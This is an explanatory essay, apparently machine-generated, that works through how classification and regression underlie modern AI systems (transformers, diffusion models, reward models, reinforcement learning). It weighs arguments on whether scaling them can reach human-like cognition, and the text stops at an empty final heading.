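# Can scaled-up classification and regression reach human-like cognition, and could progress stall on the way?

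## What are classification and regression, and what exactly is being claimed for them?

Classification and regression are the two standard forms of prediction in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. A classifier chooses among a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". A regression estimates a number, such as a blood pressure. Most of the training behind today's neural networks, including the language models that run chatbots, is a form of one or the other. Since the early 2010s, researchers have argued about whether these two operations can reproduce human thought if they are scaled up enough. Some think they will. Others expect progress to stop well short of that, and think people will have to invent other methods.

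### Regression: fitting a line

The Geneva computer scientist François Fleuret, in *Tensor basics and linear regression*, introduces regression with a table of people's ages and systolic blood pressures (the higher of the two numbers in a reading). The task is to predict the pressure from the age, and the model is a straight line:

predicted pressure = a × age + b

The numbers a and b are the model's parameters, the part that training can adjust. In a neural network people usually call them weights. Each choice of a and b gives a different line, so training needs some way to tell good lines from bad ones. That is the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For regression the usual loss is the mean squared error: subtract each person's true pressure from the predicted one, square the difference, and average over everybody. For N people with ages xₙ and pressures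 yₙ,

L(a, b) = (1/N) Σₙ (a·xₙ + b − yₙ)²

For the first fifteen people in Fleuret's table, the line with the lowest loss is roughly 95.6 + 1.05 × age, which predicts a blood pressure of about 145 for a 47-year-old. Of the two 47-year-olds in the group, one has a pressure of exactly 145 and the other has a pressure of 220. The second person accounts for about four fifths of the total squared error. Fleuret concludes that the line captures the general trend and predicts better than ignoring age would, but does badly on some individuals.

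A line this simple has an exact solution that a little algebra will deliver. Neural networks don't, so they get their parameters by gradient descent. Start from arbitrary values. For each parameter, work out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly; the list of these slopes is the gradient. Then move every parameter a little way downhill, and repeat:

new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss at old w)

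Here w stands for the parameters, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose that a stays fixed at 1 and b starts at 0. The predictions for the fifteen people are then about 98 points too low on average. The slope of the loss with respect to b is twice that average error, or −196, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises b to 19.6. The next step raises it to 35.3, and the steps keep shrinking as b settles near 98. If the learning rate is too small, training takes too many steps, and if it is too large, the values bounce around the minimum and never settle. According to Fleuret's *The Little Book of Deep Learning*, a real network typically needs several million steps, each computed from a small batch of examples.

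### Classification: sorting messages

A spam filter has the same parts and a different output. Describe each message by a few numbers: how often the word "free" occurs, how many links it has, whether the sender is in the address book. Multiply each number by a weight, add them up along with a constant to get a score z, and squash the score into a probability:

p(spam) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%. (The traditional name for this classifier is, confusingly, logistic regression.) The loss is the cross-entropy. For each message, take the probability that the model assigned to the correct label, take the logarithm, flip the sign, and average:

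L = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(correct label of message n)

With natural logarithms, a spam message that the model rates 90% likely to be spam adds 0.11 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 1% it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. Fleuret shows in *Gradient descent* that no formula gives the best weights directly, so training has to search for them step by step.

The filter's owner cares about the number of misfiled messages, but a tiny change to a weight usually moves no message from one folder to the other. The count then stays the same, which leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow. Training therefore uses cross-entropy as a substitute, because it provides a slope.

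For more than two categories, the model computes one score per category, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(category k) = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The categories can be a thousand kinds of object in photographs, or the tens of thousands of word pieces in a language model's vocabulary. A chatbot is a classifier in the sense that it repeatedly predicts which word piece comes next, which Fleuret calls "iterated classification".

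The border between classification and regression is fuzzy, since a classifier can work by regression on the category scores, as Fleuret notes in *Loss and risk*. They differ mostly in whether an answer can be nearly right. Predicting 146 for a pressure of 145 is close, but predicting "cat" for a dog is simply wrong, at least under the loss.

### What scaling adds

The blood-pressure line has two parameters. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had 60 million, and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion. Scaling a model means increasing its parameters, its training data and the computation used, usually all together. Fleuret's talk *The Path to AI*, which runs from the blood-pressure fit to language models, sums up the surprise of the past decade as "Stupid learning leads to smart models", but ends with a list of what is still missing, including "fundamental capabilities"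 that present network designs lack.

Scaling up does not always help. A line fitted to a billion more people is still a line, and it still makes the same prediction for every 47-year-old. A model with many parameters can instead fit the quirks of its training examples and fail on new ones, so the loss that matters is the loss on examples kept out of training. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists further conditions. Lowering the loss must keep bringing the model closer to the data, however low the loss already is, and the data must contain almost endless structure that a model can learn, because a larger network cannot improve on a small one that already solves the task completely.

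### How the dispute arose

Fleuret describes AlexNet as a twenty-year-old design made a hundred times larger and trained on a correspondingly larger dataset. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall in their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, that it almost halved the error rate in that year's ImageNet competition, which involved recognising a thousand classes of object. Speech recognition improved in much the same way at about the same time.

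Critics accepted the results but questioned what kind of ability produced them. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, described deep learning (neural networks with many layers) as fitting functions to data, and argued that the tasks it had mastered barely rose to the level of what many animals can do. His examples were eagles, which see better than any laboratory system, and dogs, which react to human speech. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing in Nautilus, called deep learning "a terrific tool" for some problems, particularly "perceptual classification". Bengio and two colleagues who had done as much as anyone to make deep learning work agreed in that same 2021 lecture that it was most successful at perception, and wrote that scaling alone could not overcome its "fundamental deficiencies".

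### The claim, in two parts

Sarah Constantin's essay *strong ai isn't here yet* (2017) rejects the view that larger, improved versions of the neural networks of the time would soon match human cognition without any fundamental change in how they work. Three years later, the pseudonymous writer Gwern defended a similar claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, after GPT-3 had kept improving with size when most people, including Gwern, expected the returns to fade. The claim still has influential supporters. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, stood by a hypothesis from 2017 in a February 2026 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* lists Amodei's ingredients as computation, the amount of data, its quality and spread, the length of training, an objective that scales, and two technical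 matters of numerical stability. Amodei counts reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely, as such an objective.

These versions are less clear than they seem about how much novelty they allow. Constantin counted neural networks and backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient through many layers, as major advances, and new network designs as minor ones. By that standard the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, was a minor advance that arrived a few months after the essay. A position that allows occasional minor advances alongside scaling is much easier to defend than one that allows only scaling, and refuting it would take a different sort of evidence.

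The claim has two parts. The first is that scaled-up classification and regression are enough for human-like cognition. The second is that progress towards that point is smooth.

"Human-like cognition" can mean at least three things here. People often mean performance, that is, results as good as a person's. AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go, so it passed that test for that game, whatever went on inside it. (Darwiche objects to crediting the win to function fitting, because AlphaGo combined neural networks with older techniques such as searching through possible moves.)

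Flexibility of learning, the ability to pick up something new from little experience, is a harder standard. Bengio and colleagues point out that people learn to drive with a few hours of practice because they already know so much about the world. The model that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, or hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, and billions more in simulation, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the news site Transformer. A system with that much experience could match a good driver on every road in the country without meeting this standard.

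The remaining meaning concerns whether a network reaches its answers the way a brain does. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Fleuret, in *What is really happening?*, describes work by Yamins and DiCarlo that used a network's internal activity to predict how neurons fire in a monkey looking at the same pictures. The network's late layers best predicted activity in a late stage of the visual cortex, and earlier layers did better for an earlier stage. But changes too small for a person to see can make such a network mislabel a picture, and backpropagation resembles no known biological mechanism.

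Progress is "smooth" if it has no discontinuities, which are clear departures from an earlier trend in either direction. AlexNet's result in 2012 was a jump. As an example of a stall, Darwiche points to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules drawn up in interviews with specialists. Some of their builders claimed that they outperformed human experts, particularly in medical diagnosis. Researchers then found that such programs could not meet the field's ambitions, and the period that followed became known as the AI winter.

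Either part of the claim could be true without the other. AlexNet shows sufficiency without smoothness on the narrow task of recognising objects in photographs. Its basic design had been sufficient for two decades, but performance jumped only when computers became fast enough and datasets large enough. Progress on the rest of human cognition might likewise stall for a long time for lack of chips or data, even if the method is already right.

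The blood-pressure line illustrates the reverse. As the table grows from fifteen people to fifteen thousand, the average error on new people falls gradually towards a floor, without departing from the trend. The floor is well above zero because age does not fully determine blood pressure. Language models could be on a similar curve, with a floor short of human ability. Progress might also stay smooth because researchers keep supplying new inventions at a steady rate, in which case a straight line on a chart would be poor evidence that scaling caused the progress.

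## How is a modern AI system built from these two operations?

Fleuret illustrates language models with the unfinished sentence "the cat is drinking", for which a good model should predict "milk" as a likely next word. Tracing those four words through the network shows where classification takes place and how much of the machinery is neither classification nor regression.

The network is a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

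### From words to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Here the tokens are "the", "cat", "is", "drink" and "ing". The list of all possible tokens is the model's vocabulary, and the model's builders partly choose its contents. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer with 196,608 entries, built from a corpus with extra Korean text. It splits numbers into single digits to help with arithmetic.

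Every token has an ID number. In GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, "induction" is number 14,355. The numbering is arbitrary, so the network uses the ID only to look up a vector (a list of numbers) in a table. In the largest GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the table accounts for about 80 million of the model's 1.56 billion parameters. Training adjusts the table along with the other parameters. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) explains that "buy" and "purchase" end up with similar vectors because they appear near the same words. The next step, attention, does not depend on word order, so the original design adds a second vector to each token's own to mark its position.

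### Attention

So far the vector for "ing" contains nothing about cats or drinking. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of weights, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position j (multiply entry by entry, then add up). The result is a score for each j. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is an average of the values with those weights:

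output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

If "drink" gets a weight of 0.6, "cat" gets 0.3 and the other words share the remaining 0.1, the new vector at "ing" is mostly the value from "drink", with some of the value from "cat" mixed in.

Training sets the three matrices, which the network then uses to compute new weights for each sentence, so it is slightly imprecise to call the weights themselves learned, as people often do. The spam filter in the previous section gave the word "free" the same weight in every message, whereas in a transformer the influence of one word on another depends on both words and on all the competing ones.

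Dividing by √d keeps the scores small enough for gradient descent to work. In the original design, queries have length d = 64. The dot product of two random vectors of that length, with entries of typical size 1, has a typical size of √64 = 8. Scores that large push softmax towards weights of almost exactly 0 or 1, where the slopes nearly vanish and gradient descent gets stuck.

A model that predicts the next token must not use later ones, because they contain the answer. The network therefore sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. One pass over a text then gives a valid prediction at every position, so training can use all the predictions at once. The recurrent networks that transformers replaced had to pass information along one word at a time.

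Each layer runs several of these averages in parallel with separate matrices, 8 in the original and 96 in the largest GPT-3. A drawback of attention is that the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that accepts a million tokens. To handle that length, the model compresses the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into shared entries, at a ratio of 4 to 1 in some layers and 128 to 1 in others.

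### Feed-forward layers and depth

After attention, the vector at each position goes separately through a small network of two layers:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

In the original transformer, this layer expands 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. Without the replacement, the two multiplications that expand and shrink the numbers would be equivalent to a single one, and the layer could represent only a many-dimensional version of the blood-pressure line.

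Attention and a feed-forward network together make a block, and a model stacks many blocks, with 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 96 in the largest GPT-3. The attention and feed-forward parts each add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. Fleuret counts these "skip connections" among four tricks that make very deep networks trainable. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two models, each of the 61 blocks has 384 alternative feed-forward networks, called experts. A block uses six of them for each token, plus one more that always runs, so the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time.

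None of the parts described so far performs classification or regression. The training data doesn't specify which word "ing" should draw on or what the vector in the thirtieth block should be. These parts learn because the gradient of a loss, computed at the end of the network, runs back through them.

### Classification over the vocabulary

After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector at "ing" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2 for "milk", 1 for "water" and 0 for "tea". Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the text continues with "milk", the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. If it continues with "tea", the loss is 2.41.

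The slope of the loss with respect to each token's score is the token's probability minus 1 if the token is correct, and its probability otherwise. With "milk" correct, the slopes are −0.33 for "milk", 0.24 for "water" and 0.09 for "tea". A step downhill therefore raises the score of "milk" and lowers the others, "water" more than "tea". Backpropagation uses these slopes to compute the slope for every number in the matrices of every block and in the table of token vectors.

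A longer text works the same way. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes this out for expert solutions to physics problems:

loss = −Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | the problem and all earlier tokens)

Each token is a separate classification problem, and the text supplies the label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than people could have labelled by hand.

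To generate text, the system draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Before softmax, it divides all the scores by a setting called temperature. In the example, the probability of "milk" rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2. Pietsch notes that the text is most human-like when the system sometimes picks a less probable token.

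A next-token predictor can also do other classification tasks. Fleuret gives a model a few statements labeled by subject, such as "physics" for one about boiling water, followed by a statement with no label. The most likely next token is then the missing label. This requires no new output layer or further training.

Designs continue to change around this core. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) splits a 40-layer network into two halves with different roles. The model in *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) belongs to a family that starts from a text with masked tokens and fills them in over several passes, in no fixed order, rather than predicting the next token. It still uses a transformer and chooses each missing token from a vocabulary.

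### Regression: pictures from noise

Image generators rely on regression. In the method of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training takes a real picture x, a random amount of noise ε, and a random step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes them:

noisy picture = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. By step 500 the mixture is 0.28 times the picture plus 0.96 times the noise. The network receives the mixture and the step number, and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate:

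L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(noisy picture, t)‖²

This is the loss from the blood-pressure example, except that a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels requires 196,608 estimates at once. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise in each of 1,000 steps.

Generating an image in many steps gets around a weakness of regression. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of all the possible answers, so a network that had to produce a picture of a church in one step would output a blur of all churches. When the network removes noise gradually, and the procedure adds a little fresh randomness along the way, the early steps settle the rough layout and leave fewer possibilities for the later steps to average over.

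Ho and colleagues arrived at this loss partly by experiment. Their derivation gives different weights to different noise levels, but they got better pictures without the weights. On a standard set of small photographs, dropping them reduced a measure of the distance between generated and real images from 13.51 to 3.17.

Designers can also choose what the network estimates. *FullFlow* (2026) uses a common variant in which the noisy picture lies on a straight line between pure noise and the real picture, and the network estimates the "velocity" along that line, which is the picture minus the noise. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that simple algebra converts an estimate of the noise, the clean picture or the velocity into either of the others. The three can still differ in how easy they are to learn. *Back to Basics* (2025) argues for estimating the clean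 picture, because real pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, while noise fills all of it.

### Scoring answers

A network trained only to continue text will follow a question with more questions if that is the pattern in similar documents. To turn it into an assistant, the developer must train it further, using some measure of which answers are good.

The traditional approach is a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number, r. People are bad at assigning such numbers consistently but fairly good at comparing two answers, so the training data consists of pairs. For answers A and B to the same question, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

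p(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The formula is the same as the spam filter's, with the difference between the two scores in place of z. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, because only the difference matters.

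Reinforcement learning often needs a second kind of estimate, called the value, which is how much reward to expect from a half-finished answer or a position in a board game. Training a value network is regression that minimizes the squared difference between the estimate and the eventual reward. If the system wins seven games out of ten from similar positions, the best estimate is 0.7.

Developers can replace both of these components. *DeepSeek-V4* reports dropping reward models that output a single number. For tasks that can't be checked mechanically, the language model itself judges each answer by using next-token prediction to write an assessment that follows a rubric. Reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answering. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, also replaces the value network by comparing each answer's score with the average score of a group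 of answers to the same question.

### Reinforcement learning as classification on the model's own successes

Suppose that the model answers a maths question and a checker returns a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The checker gives gradient descent no slope to follow, for the same reason that counting misfiled messages gave none. A short derivation gets round this. Write π(y) for the probability that the model produces the answer y, and ∇ for the gradient. The expected reward is

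J = Σ_y π(y) · r(y)

Only π depends on the weights, so

∇J = Σ_y r(y) · ∇π(y)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, which means that ∇π = π · ∇log π. Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = average over the model's own answers of r(y) · ∇log π(y)

Supervised fine-tuning is classification on human-written answers. It follows the average of ∇log π(y*), where y* is the human's answer. Reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two expressions. Both raise the log-probability of an answer, token by token, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the answer itself and the reward sets its weight. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers add nothing to the gradient and right ones act as labels.

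The match is still inexact, and Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, work out by how much. Say the model tries a question eight times and succeeds twice. The policy gradient adds up the two successful gradients and divides by eight. Classification on the two successes would divide by two. Across many questions, the policy gradient therefore weights each one by the model's chance of solving it, so a question with a 1% success rate gets a ninetieth of the weight of one with a 90% rate. In terms of the success probability p, classification maximises log p, which is equal to an infinite series:

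log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues instead divided by the number of successes, which adds more terms as the number of attempts grows. Their method outperformed the usual ones, including GRPO, on every model and task they tried.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, extend this idea to the whole of training by using a single loss. Tokens from ordinary text get a weight of 1. Correct answers from the model get a weight of 1 divided by the success rate, so if two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 4. Wrong answers get a weight of zero. This allows text and the model's own answers to be mixed in the same batch. On reasoning puzzles, the best mixtures were more accurate than the usual sequence of separate stages, although the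 sequence did better at some intermediate amounts of compute. The largest model had 0.76 billion parameters, so nobody can tell from these results whether the advantage would hold at the size of DeepSeek-V4. The mathematical equivalence doesn't depend on size, but it holds only for suitable forms of reinforcement learning.

Even then, the training differs from ordinary classification. A photograph of a dog keeps its label throughout training, but here each update changes the answers the model will produce next, and so changes the training data. Many methods also subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that failures get negative weights. With two successes in eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25, so a success gets a weight of +0.75 and a failure −0.25. For the plain policy gradient, a suitable baseline reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction,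 but individual updates now lower the probability of specific wrong answers, which no labelled example does.

For its final training stage, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. It then trained a single student model, on text the student wrote, to match the specialists' probabilities for every possible next token. This resembles classification with a spread of probabilities as the label instead of one correct token, though the formula measures the mismatch in the opposite direction from cross-entropy.

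### Reasoning and tools

Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A model asked for 17 × 24 can try to produce the answer immediately, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, after which 408 is an easy prediction. People call such intermediate text a chain of thought. Prompting models with worked examples improved their results dramatically, according to Fleuret, and developers then used reinforcement learning to encourage more of it. Models that went through this training are known as reasoning models. (The extra steps also add to what a transformer can compute in principle, a matter for the next section.)

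The derivation above needs little change. The chain and the final answer are one long output, and the checker looks only at the answer. In the notation of Tajwar and colleagues, the probability of a correct answer is the sum over all the chains that lead to it:

p(correct) = Σ over chains z that end in the right answer of π(z)

No one labels the intermediate steps, so a chain of reasoning that contains a mistake but reaches the correct answer by luck gets the same weight as a sound one.

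Developers can also control how much a model writes. DeepSeek trained three modes with different penalties on length and different limits on context, the text the model can take in at once. In the company's tests of reasoning and knowledge, the context limit was 8,000 tokens for the mode without a chain of thought and 384,000 for the longest mode.

Tools extend the same loop beyond the model's own text. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a format in which the model writes a special marker, along with a tool's name and settings. When an ordinary program detects the marker, it runs the tool and adds the result to the context as more tokens. The network then continues predicting. An agent is a model working towards a goal over many rounds of this loop. In DeepSeek's programming tests, agents had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and could take up to 500 steps.

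Some decisions in such a system are literally classification. DeepSeek determines whether a message needs a web search by adding a special token to the end of it and reading the model's prediction. Other developers would use a separate small model for this.

### What has to come from elsewhere

Developers must supply the data for both operations. DeepSeek's staff filtered out machine-generated web pages, favoured scientific papers and other long documents, and added records of agents at work. Song and colleagues propose using one loss for all of training, which would leave data as the main thing to design: what to include, in what proportions, and when. They found no mixture that was best for everything.

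The losses also don't measure whether the targets are good. Training with cross-entropy fits wrong labels as readily as right ones, and a policy gradient reinforces whatever the checker accepts. Someone has to write the test cases for a programming task or the rubric for an essay. Mathematics and code are convenient because a program can do much of the checking.

Exploration is a harder gap to fill. If all of the model's attempts at a question fail, the methods of Tajwar and Song don't update the model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 16 attempts, that is about 15% when p is 1%. When p is one in ten thousand, it is 0.16%, and the question is close to useless for training. Getting the first successes then takes something else, such as earlier training on human text, easier versions of the problem, or far more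 attempts.

Search, which here means producing many candidates and keeping the best, usually happens in software around the network. For its most intensive test on formal mathematics, DeepSeek had its model write informal solutions, filtered them with the model's own checks, and passed the remaining ones to an agent working with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. All the candidates were produced by next-token prediction, but only proofs that passed a strict verifier counted, and the verifier guaranteed their correctness.

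A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the context serves as its memory during a task. DeepSeek's system keeps the model's earlier reasoning throughout a task that uses tools, but in ordinary conversation it deletes that reasoning when the user sends a new message. The system must save anything needed beyond the context in a file or database.

Even training needs more than a loss and a gradient. During DeepSeek's runs, the loss spiked suddenly, and the spikes kept coming back when engineers restarted from an earlier point. The two fixes that worked were choosing the experts for each token using slightly out-of-date weights and capping extreme values inside the feed-forward networks. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why they work.

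### Is "only classification and regression" accurate?

Describing a modern AI system as classification and regression is close to accurate for its losses. Next-token training, fine-tuning on human answers and pairwise reward models are classification, while noise prediction and value estimates are regression. Reinforcement learning needs a qualification, because the model generates its own labels and an external checker determines which ones count. Calling this classification is a fair description of the gradient, but it leaves out the checker, which provides much of the information.

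"Scaled-up classification and regression" is a poor description of a complete AI system. Darwiche's point about the role of search in AlphaGo also applies to DeepSeek's theorem prover. Anyone who argues that scaled-up classification is sufficient for human-like cognition has to decide whether the claim includes verifiers, tools and external memory. If it does, the claim is more plausible and less surprising.

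The word "only" also suggests a limit that the training loss doesn't imply. A loss specifies how to score the network's output, but not what the network computes to produce it. The spam filter and DeepSeek-V4 both learn by minimising cross-entropy, and nobody could work out from that fact what either can do.

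## Could such a system, in principle, compute and learn what a human mind does?

A network trained by classification can match a human mind only if three things are true. Some setting of its weights has to produce the right outputs. Training has to find that setting, or one close to it, with a realistic amount of data and computation. The loss also has to favor that setting, because gradient descent is guided only by the loss. These are separate conditions, and people on opposite sides often argue about different ones. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they assert. Surprisingly many turned out to be about what networks can learn, including some that seem to be about what networks can represent.

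### What the weights can represent

The usual starting point is a family of results from around 1990 called universal approximation theorems. Take any continuous function f of several numbers, each within a fixed range, and any tolerance ε, however small. Then some network with a single hidden layer has an output g such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the range

With one input it is easy to see why. The feed-forward layers in the previous section replace negative numbers with zero, and three units of that kind can make a tent:

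max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

This tent-shaped function is zero until x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there. If we center one tent on each age from 20 to 80 and make it as high as the average blood pressure at that age, the sum of the tents passes through all 61 averages, with straight lines in between. With narrow enough tents, the sum can follow any continuous curve as closely as we like, which the straight line fitted to Fleuret's table cannot do.

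The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It puts no useful limit on the size of the network. A grid with ten points per input has 100 points for two inputs and 10²⁰ for twenty, and some functions need networks that grow this fast. The theorem also covers only the chosen range of inputs. The network made of tents, for example, predicts a blood pressure of zero for a 95-year-old, who is outside that range. Nor does the theorem give a method for finding the weights. Being able to approximate any continuous function is also not enough to make a system a promising route to human-like cognition, since a big enough table of stored answers can do the same.

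The theorem does rule out the objection that no network could ever encode a given mechanism. Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that human-level language requires a model of the world and that language models lack one. Guerzhoy treats this as a claim about learning, since a large enough network could encode such a model in principle. Simpler predictors do lack capacity. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, so it can't add two integers of arbitrary length, however much text it is trained on. Guerzhoy interprets the phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, as comparing language models to these simpler predictors.

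All of this assumes that what a mind does is computable. Roger Penrose has used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that human thought goes beyond what any standard computer can do. If he is right, no approach to AI that runs on ordinary computers, including scaling, can reproduce all of human thought. In most of the dispute over scaling, both sides assume that the mind is computable.

### One pass, and many

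Text inputs can have any length, but the number of blocks is fixed, a problem that universal approximation does not cover. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 blocks whether the prompt is ten tokens long or a million. A longer prompt gets more total computation, but the extra work runs in parallel, so the number of consecutive steps stays the same.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that circuits of a fixed depth can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass, if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. These circuits can add, multiply and sort, but according to a widely believed conjecture, they can't do certain tasks that seem to require one step after another.

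Suppose that a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists a long series of swaps: 2 with 5, 1 with 2, and so on. Where does the ball end up? If the conjecture holds, no single transformer can answer correctly in one pass for lists of every length. (With four cups or fewer, mathematicians know a shortcut of fixed depth.)

Intermediate steps remove the difficulty. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each new token is easy to predict because it depends only on the previous position and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that for a prompt of length n, writing about log n intermediate tokens helps only slightly. Writing about n of them is enough to track the ball, or to do any other task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading. If the number of tokens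 can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly those problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of n. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token records one step of the machine, and attention retrieves what the machine last wrote in its current cell.

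The limit on a single pass applies to inputs of unbounded length and may not matter at a given size. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for a thousand swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a depth proportional to log n is sufficient. However, Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions choose the weights by hand, so although a transformer could run any polynomial-time program, gradient descent may never find the weights for a particular one.

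Human thought might require more than polynomial time, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor had a similar worry. A mind has to work out which of its beliefs are relevant to a new event. In its general form, that problem is computationally intractable, meaning the time needed to solve it grows too fast for any computer to keep up. But nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy treats Fodor's argument as a possible limit, not an established one. A machine could also use fast approximations if that is how people manage.

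### The argument that learning is intractable

The strongest theoretical claim against learning human cognition from data comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that cognition is computation and that a suitable program exists, but claim to prove that no realistic amount of resources would be enough to find it.

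Their argument is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, b. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must produce a program no longer than some limit K. It succeeds if

Pr[A(s) is a human-like behaviour] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

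where A(s) is the program's response, B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the subset that a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description in bits. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,024 behaviours and four of them are human-like, guessing works 0.39% of the time. The advantage ε(n) can be as small as 1/n², or any other fixed power. For descriptions of 100 bits, 1/n² is 0.01%, so a success rate of 0.40% would do. Even then, her method only has to produce such a program with some probability that isn't negligible.

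The proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples that each pair a string of bits x with a single bit y, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to say which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara to show that this task is intractable, assuming a conjecture related to P ≠ NP that most computer scientists accept.

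Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. We call each x a "situation" and each y a "behaviour", and give her the examples. We test the program she produces on fresh examples, repeat the process several times, and keep the best program. If it clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, there almost certainly isn't one. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she cannot have such a method.

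Van Rooij and colleagues draw the sweeping conclusion from this that any AI system produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the result to separate abilities such as language and reasoning, and they say that building a mind piece by piece won't help, because fitting the pieces together would then be intractable.

### The reply, and what is left

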